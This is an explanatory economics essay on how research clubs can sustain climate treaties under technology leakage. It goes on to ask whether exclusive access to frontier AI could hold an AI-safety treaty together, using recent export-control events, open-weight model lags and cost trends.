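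Differences between countries may also contribute. Lessmann and Edenhofer left differences between regions for later work, whereas in STACO a region that suffers little from climate change or has few cheap ways to abate gains little from better mitigation technology. Japan, acting alone, would cut its emissions in 2050 by only about 2 per cent. Such a region gains little from a benefit that depends on how much it abates, unless it joins a treaty that makes it abate more.

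The two groups do not seem to disagree about free-riding itself. *The Stability and Effectiveness of Climate Coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues, 2015) compared five models, including STACO and one from the Potsdam institute where Lessmann and Edenhofer worked. According to Nagashima's summary, stable coalitions were small in all five when countries did not pay one another. Payments designed to give each member at least what it would get by leaving could secure half or more of the gains from full cooperation.

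Later work has not settled how much research cooperation can add. In *Environmental agreements, research and technological spillovers*, Eichner and Kollenbach (2022) found that the stable coalition can grow when members decide on research jointly, and also when they transfer technology to each other. But when they fitted their model to data, the coalition under a complete contract was still quite small.

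### The cost of an unrelated benefit

If Lessmann and Edenhofer are right, the best inducement to join a climate treaty is shared research unrelated to the climate, such as research that raises productivity. A country that leaves the treaty loses access to this research and gains nothing from the members' continued use of it. But productivity research does nothing for the environment by itself. If the six countries shared mitigation research without signing any treaty, each would abate 2.25 units instead of 1, and total abatement would rise from 6 units to 13.5. If they shared productivity research instead, total abatement would stay at 6, and in a model where emissions grow with output, the countries might pollute more. A productivity club therefore helps the environment only if its members keep the research tied to the treaty.

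More signatories do not always mean lower emissions, either. When four countries share mitigation research, each abates 7 units and total abatement is 30. A productivity club with a v of 1 attracts five countries, but total abatement is only 26. With a v of 1.5, it attracts all six and the total is 36. In Lessmann and Edenhofer's results, productivity research did more for both the environment and welfare, but the example shows that this need not hold when the club is worth less.

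Members could try to get both advantages by withholding productivity research from outsiders while giving mitigation technology to everyone. But cheaper abatement would also make free-riding more tempting. If the cost of abatement fell to 1/2.25 of its original level for all six countries, whether or not they signed, every payoff from abatement would be 2.25 times as large, and so would the gain from leaving. To keep all six in the agreement, each partner's productivity research would have to be worth about 3.4 instead of 1.5.

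## 2006 to the present: what happens when research leaks to outsiders

Carraro and Siniscalco assumed that a country outside the club gets none of its research. Real research is harder to contain, because scientists publish and change jobs, firms take apart their rivals' products, and patents expire. From 2006, several economists studied what happens when outsiders get some or all of the research. They call this leakage, a term also used for an unrelated effect, the rise in outsiders' emissions.

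### Leakage in the six-country example

If a member's research is worth v to each of its partners and excludability is e, it is worth (1−e)v to each outsider. A country that leaves a coalition of k therefore goes on receiving (1−e)v(k−1) from the remaining members and loses only ev(k−1). It stays if

(k−1)(k−3)/2 ≤ ev(k−1), or k ≤ 3 + 2ev.

This is the earlier limit, 3 + 2v, with ev in place of v. The table shows the outcome when v is 1.5.

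| Excludability, e | Stable size | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Total abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 20 | – | 36 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 14 | 22.5 | 26 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10.5 | 12 |

If all the research leaks, three countries sign, the same number as without a club, and more valuable research does not add any. If only part of it leaks, more valuable research can make up for the loss. A v of 1.5 is just enough to keep six countries in the club, so one leaves after even a small leak, but a club with a v of 2 could keep all six even if a quarter of its research leaked.

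To keep n countries in the club, v must be at least (n−3)/(2e). In a six-country club with no leakage, membership must be worth at least 60 per cent as much to each country as full cooperation on abatement. If half the research leaks, that minimum rises to 120 per cent.

The formula describes a club tied to an emissions treaty. Most of the economists who studied leakage also dropped the emission limits and asked whether a treaty on research could replace them. *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, a proposal for joint research funding and technology standards, supports this change on the practical ground that nobody would have to enforce compliance. Barrett, Hoel and de Zeeuw, El-Sayed and Rubio, and Rubio alone replace limits on emissions with research or new technology. Eichner and Kollenbach link emission limits to research, as Carraro and Siniscalco did. The difference matters because a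 country that has made no promise about emissions can free-ride only by leaving others to pay for the research or to use the resulting technology.

### Technology that anyone may use

In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett took the extreme case in which e is 0. A breakthrough technology is one that eliminates emissions completely. Barrett asked whether two treaties, one to pay for the research and one to adopt the technology, could together do better than an agreement like the Kyoto Protocol.

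Getting countries to pay for the research is easier than getting them to adopt the resulting technology. Hoel and de Zeeuw explain that if the technology needs a fixed amount of research, no country wants to pay less than its share, because the project would then fail, or more, because the extra money would buy nothing. But adopting the technology costs a country more than it gains from its own lower emissions, so no country adopts it alone.

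Suppose, for example, that there are 20 countries, and that each adoption costs the adopting country c and is worth 1 to every country, including the adopter. As in Barrett's earlier example with 100 countries, the stable coalition has just enough members to make adoption worthwhile.

| Cost of adoption, c | Signatories | Combined gain | Gain if all 20 adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 30 |
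| 10.5 | 11 | 104.5 | 190 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 66 | 330 |

When adopting the technology costs 18.5, 19 of the 20 countries must sign the treaty to make adoption worthwhile, and even then they gain little. If better research lowers the cost to 3.5, four signatories are enough. The other 16 countries leave adoption to them, so four-fifths of the possible gain is lost. Every country adopts the technology on its own only when the cost falls to 1, and then no adoption treaty is necessary.

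Barrett found one exception, for technologies that become more attractive as more countries use them. Hoel and de Zeeuw describe this as increasing returns, or network externalities. Suppose that adoption is worth 1 to each country, and that it costs 10 for a country acting alone and 0.5 less for each other country that has adopted. Once 18 countries have adopted, the cost to each of the remaining two is 1, and they follow unprompted. When all 20 have adopted, each pays only 0.5, so none wants to go back. The treaty therefore only has to get enough countries to adopt for the rest to follow.

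In *Getting to Zero*, Barrett (2022) still favours treaties on technology, but now organised by sector of the world economy instead of by country. They would include technology standards, fuel standards and strategic research. Barrett proposes this partly because existing policies have achieved little, and cites estimates that British Columbia's carbon tax lowered manufacturing emissions by 4 per cent and that the European Union's emissions trading system lowered emissions by 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016.

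Hoel and de Zeeuw were more hopeful about technologies without increasing returns. In their model, more research makes adoption cheaper, and countries decide whether to join the agreement before anyone pays for research. Any country can use the results, whether or not it joins. Their example has 20 countries and an adoption cost of 225/M, where M is total spending on research.

| Outcome | Research, M | Cost of adoption | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Average payoff |
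|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cooperate | 67 | 3.4 | 13.29 | – | 13.29 |
| No coalition, but all invest | 225 | 1 | – | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Coalition of 16 | 60 | 3.75 | 8.5 | 16 | 10 |
| Coalition of 10 | 47 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 10 | 5.26 |

Without a coalition, the countries can still spend 225 between them on research, which lowers the cost of adoption to 1, so each adopts in its own interest. None of them pays less than its share, because adoption would then cost more than 1 and nobody would adopt. The countries spend more than three times as much on research this way as they would under full cooperation, but a coalition can fall back on this arrangement.

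The fallback keeps 16 countries in the coalition. If one left, the other 15 would get 7.25 each by carrying on and 7.75 by dissolving the coalition, so they would dissolve it. The country that left would then also get 7.75, less than the 8.5 it had as a member. Unlike the collapse that Chander and Tulkens assumed, this one is a credible threat because the remaining members prefer it. A seventeenth country stays out because the other 16 would carry on without it.

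The weak point is that countries acting alone could also end up in a situation where nobody invests and nobody adopts. If they expected this to follow a collapse, the remaining members would rather carry on, and the stable coalition would shrink to ten countries that gain almost nothing. The better fallback is unavailable if lowering the cost of adoption to 1 takes too much research (more than 380 in a world of 20 countries). In that case, Hoel and de Zeeuw's result is as bleak as Barrett's.

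El-Sayed and Rubio report another exception, a model by Fuhai Hong and Larry Karp (2012) in which each country joins with a certain probability. No country knows how many others will sign, so countries that dislike this risk are more likely to join. In this model, large treaties occur together with large gains.

### Sharing results without agreeing on how much to spend

El-Sayed and Rubio studied research that falls between a club good and a public good. Members of their treaty pool all their research, while outsiders get a share, 1−e, of everyone else's. Each country sets its own emissions, and more research lowers the emissions a country would produce without abatement. Members choose their research spending jointly to minimise their combined costs.

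At most six countries sign, however many there are and even when almost no research leaks. With ten countries, the stable coalition has six members if no more than 5 per cent of the research leaks, five if up to 24 per cent leaks, four if up to 48 per cent leaks, and three beyond that. This pattern resembles the one in the six-country example.

The reason is the cost of the research. A member that takes its partners' benefits into account does far more research than a country acting alone, and the amount grows with each new member. El-Sayed and Rubio compared this treaty with a research joint venture, whose members also share everything but decide for themselves how much to spend. The table shows their results for ten countries when 2.5 per cent of the research leaks.

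| All ten countries belong | Members set research jointly | Members only share results |
|---|---|---|
| Research by each member | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Research by a country that leaves | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| What leaving saves on research | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Extra climate damage to that country | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| World emissions with all ten inside | 799 | 980 |

A country gains by leaving the first agreement, because it saves 1.00 and suffers 0.69 in extra damage, but it loses by leaving the second, because the saving is tiny. El-Sayed and Rubio proved that every country joins the joint venture, no matter how many countries there are or how much research leaks, as long as members get at least slightly more than outsiders.

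But the joint venture is stable because it requires so little of its members. It reduces world emissions by only 2 per cent, from about 1,000 without any agreement. That is less than 19 per cent of what full cooperation on both research and emissions could save when there are ten countries, and less than 2 per cent when there are a hundred. A treaty of six countries that set their research jointly would bring emissions down to 973, lower than the joint venture of all ten would, so the number of signatories is a poor way to compare the two.

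### When enough research ends emissions

Rubio later found that a treaty with joint decisions on research could be both universal and worthwhile. The model uses Carraro and Siniscalco's formula for emissions, (θ − y) × q, where q is now the energy a country uses and y is the research it benefits from. Members share everything and outsiders receive part of it:

y = all members' research + (1−e) × all outsiders' research, for a member

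y = its own research + (1−e) × all other countries' research, for an outsider

When y reaches θ, energy no longer causes any emissions and further research is useless. This ceiling reverses the effect of new members on how much research each member does. In El-Sayed and Rubio's example, each member does 0.09 units of research in a coalition of two and 2 units in a coalition of ten. In Rubio's model, by contrast, members only have to reach θ together, so once they can do that, each new member reduces the amount the others must do. If θ is 1, ten members need to do 0.1 units each.

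A country that leaves loses most of this pooled research. Suppose 5 per cent of it leaks to that country. The other nine still reach the ceiling, but the country that left would have to do about 0.95 units of research itself to eliminate its own emissions. Because costs rise with the square of the amount of research, its costs would go from 0.1 to about 9.1.

The country could instead settle for a technology that still pollutes. How much research it then does depends on how much damage emissions cause. Above a certain level of damage, leaving makes the country worse off in every respect, because it does more research than it did as a member, suffers from its own emissions, and cuts its energy use to limit them.

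Rubio worked through three cases with ten countries and 5 per cent leakage.

| Damage to each country per unit of emissions | Increase in payoff from full cooperation | Stable coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 6 |
| 0.107 | 23.2% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 10 |

In the middle case, a country that leaves cuts its research from 0.1 to 0.077 and saves about 0.04. But it then emits 8.65 units and suffers 0.93 in damage from them. Every country signs in the cases where there is most to gain, unlike in Barrett's model.

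#### Does leakage help or hurt?

Rubio says in the abstract that this result requires low leakage, yet also concludes in the analysis that leakage promotes cooperation. The second claim is about the level of damage above which a country that leaves the agreement would do more research than before. By Rubio's formula, that level does fall as leakage rises, from 0.139 at 5 per cent leakage to 0.036 at 50 per cent.

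But the coalition can also hold at lower levels of damage, as the case of 0.107 shows. Its stability depends on the level at which leaving stops being worthwhile. Rubio does not report this level, but the paper's equations imply that it is about 0.011 with 5 per cent leakage and 0.017 with 50 per cent. By this measure, leakage makes the coalition modestly harder to hold together. The effect of leakage may also depend on how alike the countries are. Eichner and Kollenbach cite a 2019 paper by Bård Harstad, Francesco Lancia and Alessia Russo in which technology spillovers help cooperation among unlike countries and hamper it among similar ones.

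#### Why Rubio and Barrett disagree

The two models differ most in what happens after the research is finished. In Barrett's model, each country must still pay to adopt the technology, and it pays more than it gains itself. In Rubio's, research is the only cost of switching to clean energy, so a member that has the technology always wants to use it. Rubio's result therefore applies to clean energy that is no more expensive than fossil fuels once developed. If it remains more expensive, countries can free-ride on others' use of it even when they share the research, and Barrett's result fits better.

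Rubio also assumes that research always succeeds and that the countries are identical. Rubio expects that the full coalition might break up at low levels of damage if the countries' research costs differed greatly.

### Overlapping research clubs

A country can belong to several clubs at once. China and the European Union, for example, each belong to several partnerships on carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and keeps it underground. Silva and Yamaguchi (2021), in *Overlapping Climate Clubs*, modelled such networks, in which two countries form a club if each chooses the other. A country with several partners that are not linked to one another is a hub, and its partners are spokes. In this model, too, research replaces emission limits, because the research itself reduces emissions.

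In place of leakage, Silva and Yamaguchi studied the cost of working together. Partners may not trust one another, and distance and different working habits slow them down. A country in a team of n countries, itself included, produces

(its own research + 1/n of its partners' research) / (1 + a(n−1)),

where a measures how much each partnership reduces efficiency. If three countries each do 3 units of research and a is 0.1, each produces 5/1.2, or about 4.2 units. Working alone, each would produce 3.

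With three countries, the stable network depends on *a*. All three work together if *a* is at most about 0.12. Between about 0.12 and 0.135, one country becomes a hub for the other two. Between 0.135 and about 0.44, two countries cooperate and the third stays alone. Above about 0.44, nobody cooperates. The hub does better than its spokes because it does less research and gets the same reduction in emissions. Silva and Yamaguchi's test of stability is stricter than the usual one, since it also rules out networks that a group of countries would want to leave together.

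They found that all countries can belong to one network, even in a world of 197, if cooperation is easy enough and members do not pay one another. If payments equalise members' payoffs, each member takes the benefit to its partners into account and does more research. This makes staying out more attractive, so the full network is never stable. With no loss of efficiency, two countries cooperate in a world of three, and about 70 in a world of 197.

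El-Sayed and Rubio found the same trade-off between sharing results and deciding jointly how much research to do, although here the larger network can also be better. Silva and Yamaguchi calculate that, when cooperation is easy, the world gains if clubs forbid payments.

All these results assume that outsiders get none of the research directly. In an earlier version, *Overlapping Climate Clubs under Transaction Costs* (2018), Silva and Yamaguchi acknowledge that leakage would weaken the incentive to join. They do not calculate by how much, so their network of 197 countries is much better evidence about trust between partners than about research that is hard to contain.

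### Research tied to emission limits

Some economists kept the emission limits. In *Technology Treaties and Climate Change*, Gersbach and Riekhof combine research funding with an international market in emission permits. Each country decides how many permits to issue, but an international agency auctions a fraction of them and uses the revenue to add to what inventors earn from licensing cleaner technology. Gersbach and Riekhof find that, under plausible conditions, this leads to more innovation and lower emissions than permit trading alone. Because the scheme pays inventors more, it does not depend on withholding technology from anyone.

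Eichner and Kollenbach's model is closer to Carraro and Siniscalco's original idea. Countries repeatedly choose their emissions, their research and how much renewable energy capacity to build, such as wind and solar farms. Members may receive a larger share of one another's research than outsiders do. If the shares are equal, at most three countries sign a treaty covering all these decisions, which matches the six-country example when e is 0.

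Eichner and Kollenbach fitted the model to 2019 data for the 30 largest emitters and producers of renewable energy. They assumed that outsiders get a tenth of each country's research. They had no estimate of the share that members get, so they let it range from 15 per cent to 100 per cent, which puts e between 1/3 and 0.9. A complete contract, under which members decide everything jointly, attracts only three to five of the 30 countries. Even without leakage, their formula would give a limit of about six. In this model, leakage is therefore a smaller obstacle to membership than the research's modest value relative to the gain from free-riding.

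Less complete contracts can do much better.

| What members decide jointly | Extra access to members' research | Stable coalition among the 30 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions, research and renewable capacity | yes | 3 to 5 |
| Emissions and renewable capacity | no | at most 3 |
| Emissions | no | up to 30 |
| Emissions, with technology transfer | yes | up to 30 |
| Emissions and research | yes | up to 30 |

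The larger coalitions are possible because of a threat that Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad identified in 2016. If a treaty leaves renewable capacity to each country, members build too little just before it expires, because they cannot be sure that a new treaty will make the investment worthwhile. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If every country stays, members can avoid it by signing a treaty with no end date. If a country leaves, the others sign for only one period and wait for the full coalition to return. Meanwhile they build less capacity and emit more, which hurts the country that left. A treaty that also covers capacity removes the hold-up problem, and therefore the threat.

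All 30 countries may therefore sign even when members have no special access to research. Whether they do depends on how much countries mind using less energy, which Eichner and Kollenbach could not estimate either. Adding research to the treaty makes the coalition large in more cases, provided that enough of the research stays with members. If members get more than twice the outsiders' share (e above 0.5), deciding research jointly never makes the coalition smaller than it would be under a treaty on emissions alone. With more leakage, joint decisions can shrink the coalition, because members pay for extra research that benefits outsiders almost as much.

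When members share all their research, the treaty on emissions and research gives the highest welfare of the five treaties, and if every country signs, it achieves as much as full cooperation would. Eichner and Kollenbach recommend that governments negotiate over emissions and research but not renewable capacity.

The model makes this result more likely by assuming, for simplicity, that research lowers a country's costs by a fixed amount, however much renewable capacity the country builds. Research therefore works like productivity research. Research that made each additional wind farm cheaper would also help outsiders, as mitigation research does in Lessmann and Edenhofer's model. Eichner and Kollenbach acknowledge that they had to restrict the form of the costs to solve the model and do not know how robust the results are.

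Governments have not tried the contract that Eichner and Kollenbach recommend. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both contain declarations about technology, but Eichner and Kollenbach say these have led to neither technology transfer nor joint research among the signatories. The Montreal Protocol did set up a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to spread new technology to developing countries.

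## 2024–2026: can access to frontier AI be kept to members, and is it worth enough?

Carraro and Siniscalco wanted to reward countries for cutting their emissions by giving them access to industrial research. Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have proposed similar bargains, in which countries that accept safety rules get access to frontier AI. Whether such a bargain could hold a coalition together depends on how much of the benefit outsiders miss (e) and how much the benefit is worth (v).

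### How the model maps onto AI

The public good is a lower risk of catastrophe. A country contributes to it by making its developers test frontier models before release, and delay or abandon those that could help someone build a biological weapon or that people might lose control of. This also makes people safer in countries without such rules, but the country that regulates has slower releases and loses business. O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace* that governments may be tempted to loosen their laws to attract capital and talent, although a global catastrophe would harm them all.

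The club good could be use of frontier models, the computing power to train and run them, or the results of a joint laboratory. A country that refused the safety rules would lose whichever of these the members shared.

Access to general-purpose AI resembles productivity research, which held together a larger coalition in Lessmann and Edenhofer's model than research on cutting emissions did. It can raise output in many industries, so even a country that cares little about safety has reason to want it. Methods for making AI safer are more like research on cutting emissions. Members that share these methods run safer models, which also protects free-riders, and members would endanger themselves by withholding the methods from non-members. But just as a productivity club can increase emissions, wider access to frontier AI could increase the risk that the treaty aims to reduce. Members would therefore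 have to limit the offer to systems they considered safe to share.

### Proposals that offer access in return for safety

O'Keefe's proposal comes closest to the research club. Its members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and using measures such as export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undermining either effort. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. Most states that accepted all three commitments could join, though O'Keefe does not decide whether membership should be limited to democracies.

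The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Only the cash would be a payment between countries, and Carraro and Siniscalco found that such payments could not enlarge a coalition without some form of commitment. O'Keefe expects the threat of exclusion to work because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. In 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines needed to make them.

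Other proposals use different incentives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of ideas for treaties, describes joint laboratories that would pool members' money and talent, as well as schemes to distribute AI technology to countries far from the frontier. It cites a 2025 report by Claire Dennis and co-authors, who suggest that such sharing may also appeal to the leading countries because it could increase their share of the world market. That motive could also lead them to sell to countries outside the club. Robert Trager and co-authors propose that a state receive a safety certificate only if it restricts trade in AI products with uncertified states. Their proposal is closer to Barrett's trade sanctions than to a research club.

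*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that commercial developers serve poorly. More speculatively, the Collaborative could become a legitimate route to powerful AI for states that might otherwise race to build their own.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a more drastic version. A joint project would have a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. It would follow the model of Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global satellite network. A small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and members would ban frontier training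 outside it. If the ban held everywhere, e would be close to 1, because no rival could offer a substitute. But the ban would also have to hold in non-member countries, which would have the most reason to build their own systems. In January 2026, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* described the work as unfinished and said the organisation did not plan to continue it.

### What signatories of the Paris Call receive

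On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

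The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, support independent testing where appropriate, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build in ways of shutting their models down. Signatories receive no exclusive benefit in return, such as better access to models, chips or research, and they call in the first sentence of the text for AI that is "widely available to all". The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a repository that any country can use without signing, so e is 0 for these benefits.

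The text's provisions on test results and incident warnings could develop into something closer to a club good. The signatories do not promise to publish sensitive test results, so they could share these among themselves. They also want faster warnings about serious incidents and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. But the text reserves neither for signatories, and warnings would make a poor club good, because if a country outside the group missed a warning about an AI-driven cyberattack, attackers could use its networks to reach the members.

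### Which kinds of access members can withdraw

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can cut them off at any time. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day. The order did not require this, but the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day.

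Anthropic could thus cut off the whole world within a day, but not foreign nationals alone. A treaty would probably exclude customers by location, which is easier to check than citizenship, though people can disguise where they are or buy through an intermediary. Vetting every customer makes exclusion more precise but limits how many a developer can serve. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, so Anthropic could restore it to American organisations first and then coordinate with the government on international partners, as MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The threat of exclusion remained after access returned, because the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its security commitments, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

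Once a country has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, it can run the model on its own machines and members cannot take it back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. O'Keefe sees the same danger in benefit-sharing, because a state could leave the agreement and keep the weights or chips it had received. Carraro and Siniscalco's economic model leaves out this possibility.

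Rapid progress makes the loss less serious for the club, though not for safety. A country that left with a downloaded model would keep that model's abilities, including any dangerous ones, but would miss the next version. It would lose more by leaving if it had only hosted access, or computing time in another member's data centre. But it would depend on other countries from the start, and O'Keefe wants sharing to strengthen the countries that receive it.

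Research ideas are harder to contain, because scientists publish papers and change employers. Just knowing that a method works can save a rival months of failed experiments. Intelsat's members shared all its technical information, but a joint AI project could share less, for example by giving each founding member an encrypted piece of a model's weights so that no member could run the model alone. The project's scientists would still take what they had learned to their next jobs.

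Outsiders can also imitate a hosted model without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries. Fable 5 therefore came with a filter that passes suspicious requests to a weaker model. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. It is unclear how much these open-weight models owe to copying and how much to their developers' own research, but either way they reduce what a country would lose by staying outside the club.

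Chips are easier to withhold than ideas, but they also reach countries that are meant to be excluded. One of the Biden administration's last acts was a rule that divided the world into three groups for the export of advanced AI chips, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration planned to repeal the rule before it took effect. The rule shows how a government might vary access to chips by country, but not whether countries would accept safety obligations to get more of them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data which suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies also make their own chips, though on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing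 capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even with this disadvantage, Chinese developers have published models that are only months behind the frontier.

### How long the Mythos head start lasted

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

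A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. When a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like distillation, an older model usually answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. For most purposes, the exclusive lead had therefore lasted about two months. It ended because Anthropic chose to sell the model more widely, so a treaty club would need developers to give up such sales.

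The lead in hacking lasted longer. In November 2026, Anthropic still supplied the latest version, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI also had a restricted model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

Project Glasswing also shows that outsiders can benefit from a model they cannot use. By early June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. When a company repairs its browser or operating system, the update protects users everywhere, including in countries that would have refused to join a club. Users who receive the update late are less protected. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, reported that an open-weight model had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before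 users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

### How far behind outsiders are

Open-weight models give a rough idea of what a country could use without joining. Researchers measure how far these models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as the best open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of this lag for general ability, hacking and visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and separates those with published questions from those with private ones.

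| What the tests measured | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated attacks on networks, mid-2026 | just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Visual reasoning, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine benchmarks with published questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
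| Eight benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between results on published and private questions suggests that the shorter estimates overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. AISI's estimates may understate it, since its researchers did not tune the open models for the best results.

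These figures do not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so its 2026 results suggest that this lag has narrowed. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview. If open models matched it six or seven months later, anyone could download a model with similar skills by October or November 2026.

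The lag also depends on who joins the club. If the developers of the best open-weight models were based in member countries and stopped publishing their weights, outsiders would fall further behind.

### What a lead in time is worth

Outsiders catch up within months, so the club would mostly offer its members earlier access. The value of membership therefore depends on how long that lead lasts and how much each month of it is worth.

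Access to a fixed level of AI ability quickly becomes cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

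The price falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, by about 66 per cent a quarter. At that rate, a country that waited four months could buy the same performance for roughly a quarter of the original price. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may be able to charge a premium for new abilities only until competition and better technology drive down the price. A club that promised subsidised access to one model would therefore soon be offering very little, and would have to keep supplying newer ones.

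Open-weight models can also be cheaper than the closed models they match. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had similar results, cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An outsider would get less capable AI than members but might pay much less for it.

Frontier models can still improve a lot in a few months. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, compared with 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1, which was less than five months older. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, the score rose from 32.4 to 49.1 per cent. These gains may exaggerate the practical benefit. When Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees.

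The value of access also depends on how a country uses AI. An office that summarises documents may lose little by using a four-month-old model. A software company whose competitors can all use the newest model may lose customers, much as the firm outside the research club lost sales to rivals with lower costs. In cybersecurity, early access can give defenders time to repair a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it.

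#### An illustration with six countries

The six-country example can combine the length of the lead with its value. Let v be the value a member gets from each partner's frontier AI, compared with using year-old models. If models improve steadily, a country four months behind loses a third of that value, so e is 4/12. As before, the stable size is 3 + 2ev, rounded down and capped at six. The lags below come from the range of estimates above, but the values of v are invented. The formula also treats every country as an equal supplier, which is a poor fit for AI.

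| Outsiders' lag | e | Stable size if v = 0.6 | Stable size if v = 1.5 | Stable size if v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 months | 7/12 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 months | 5/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

When v is 0.6, the club adds no signatories unless outsiders are about ten months behind. When v is 1.5 and outsiders are four months behind, the treaty has four signatories. When v is 3, it has five at the same lag and six if the lag is seven months.

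To keep all six countries in the agreement, the members-only benefit must be worth 60 per cent of what each country gains from full cooperation. A four-month lead would therefore have to be worth 15 per cent of that gain per month, and a seven-month lead about 9 per cent. With twenty countries, a four-month lead would have to be worth about 22 per cent per month.

In practice, a country would miss more from a month without access just after a jump like the one in April 2026 than during a period of slow progress. More capable models could also make safety cooperation more valuable, which would increase the gain from free-riding, so making access more valuable would not necessarily enlarge the coalition.

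## 2024–2026: do symmetry, payoffs and credible exclusion hold for frontier AI?

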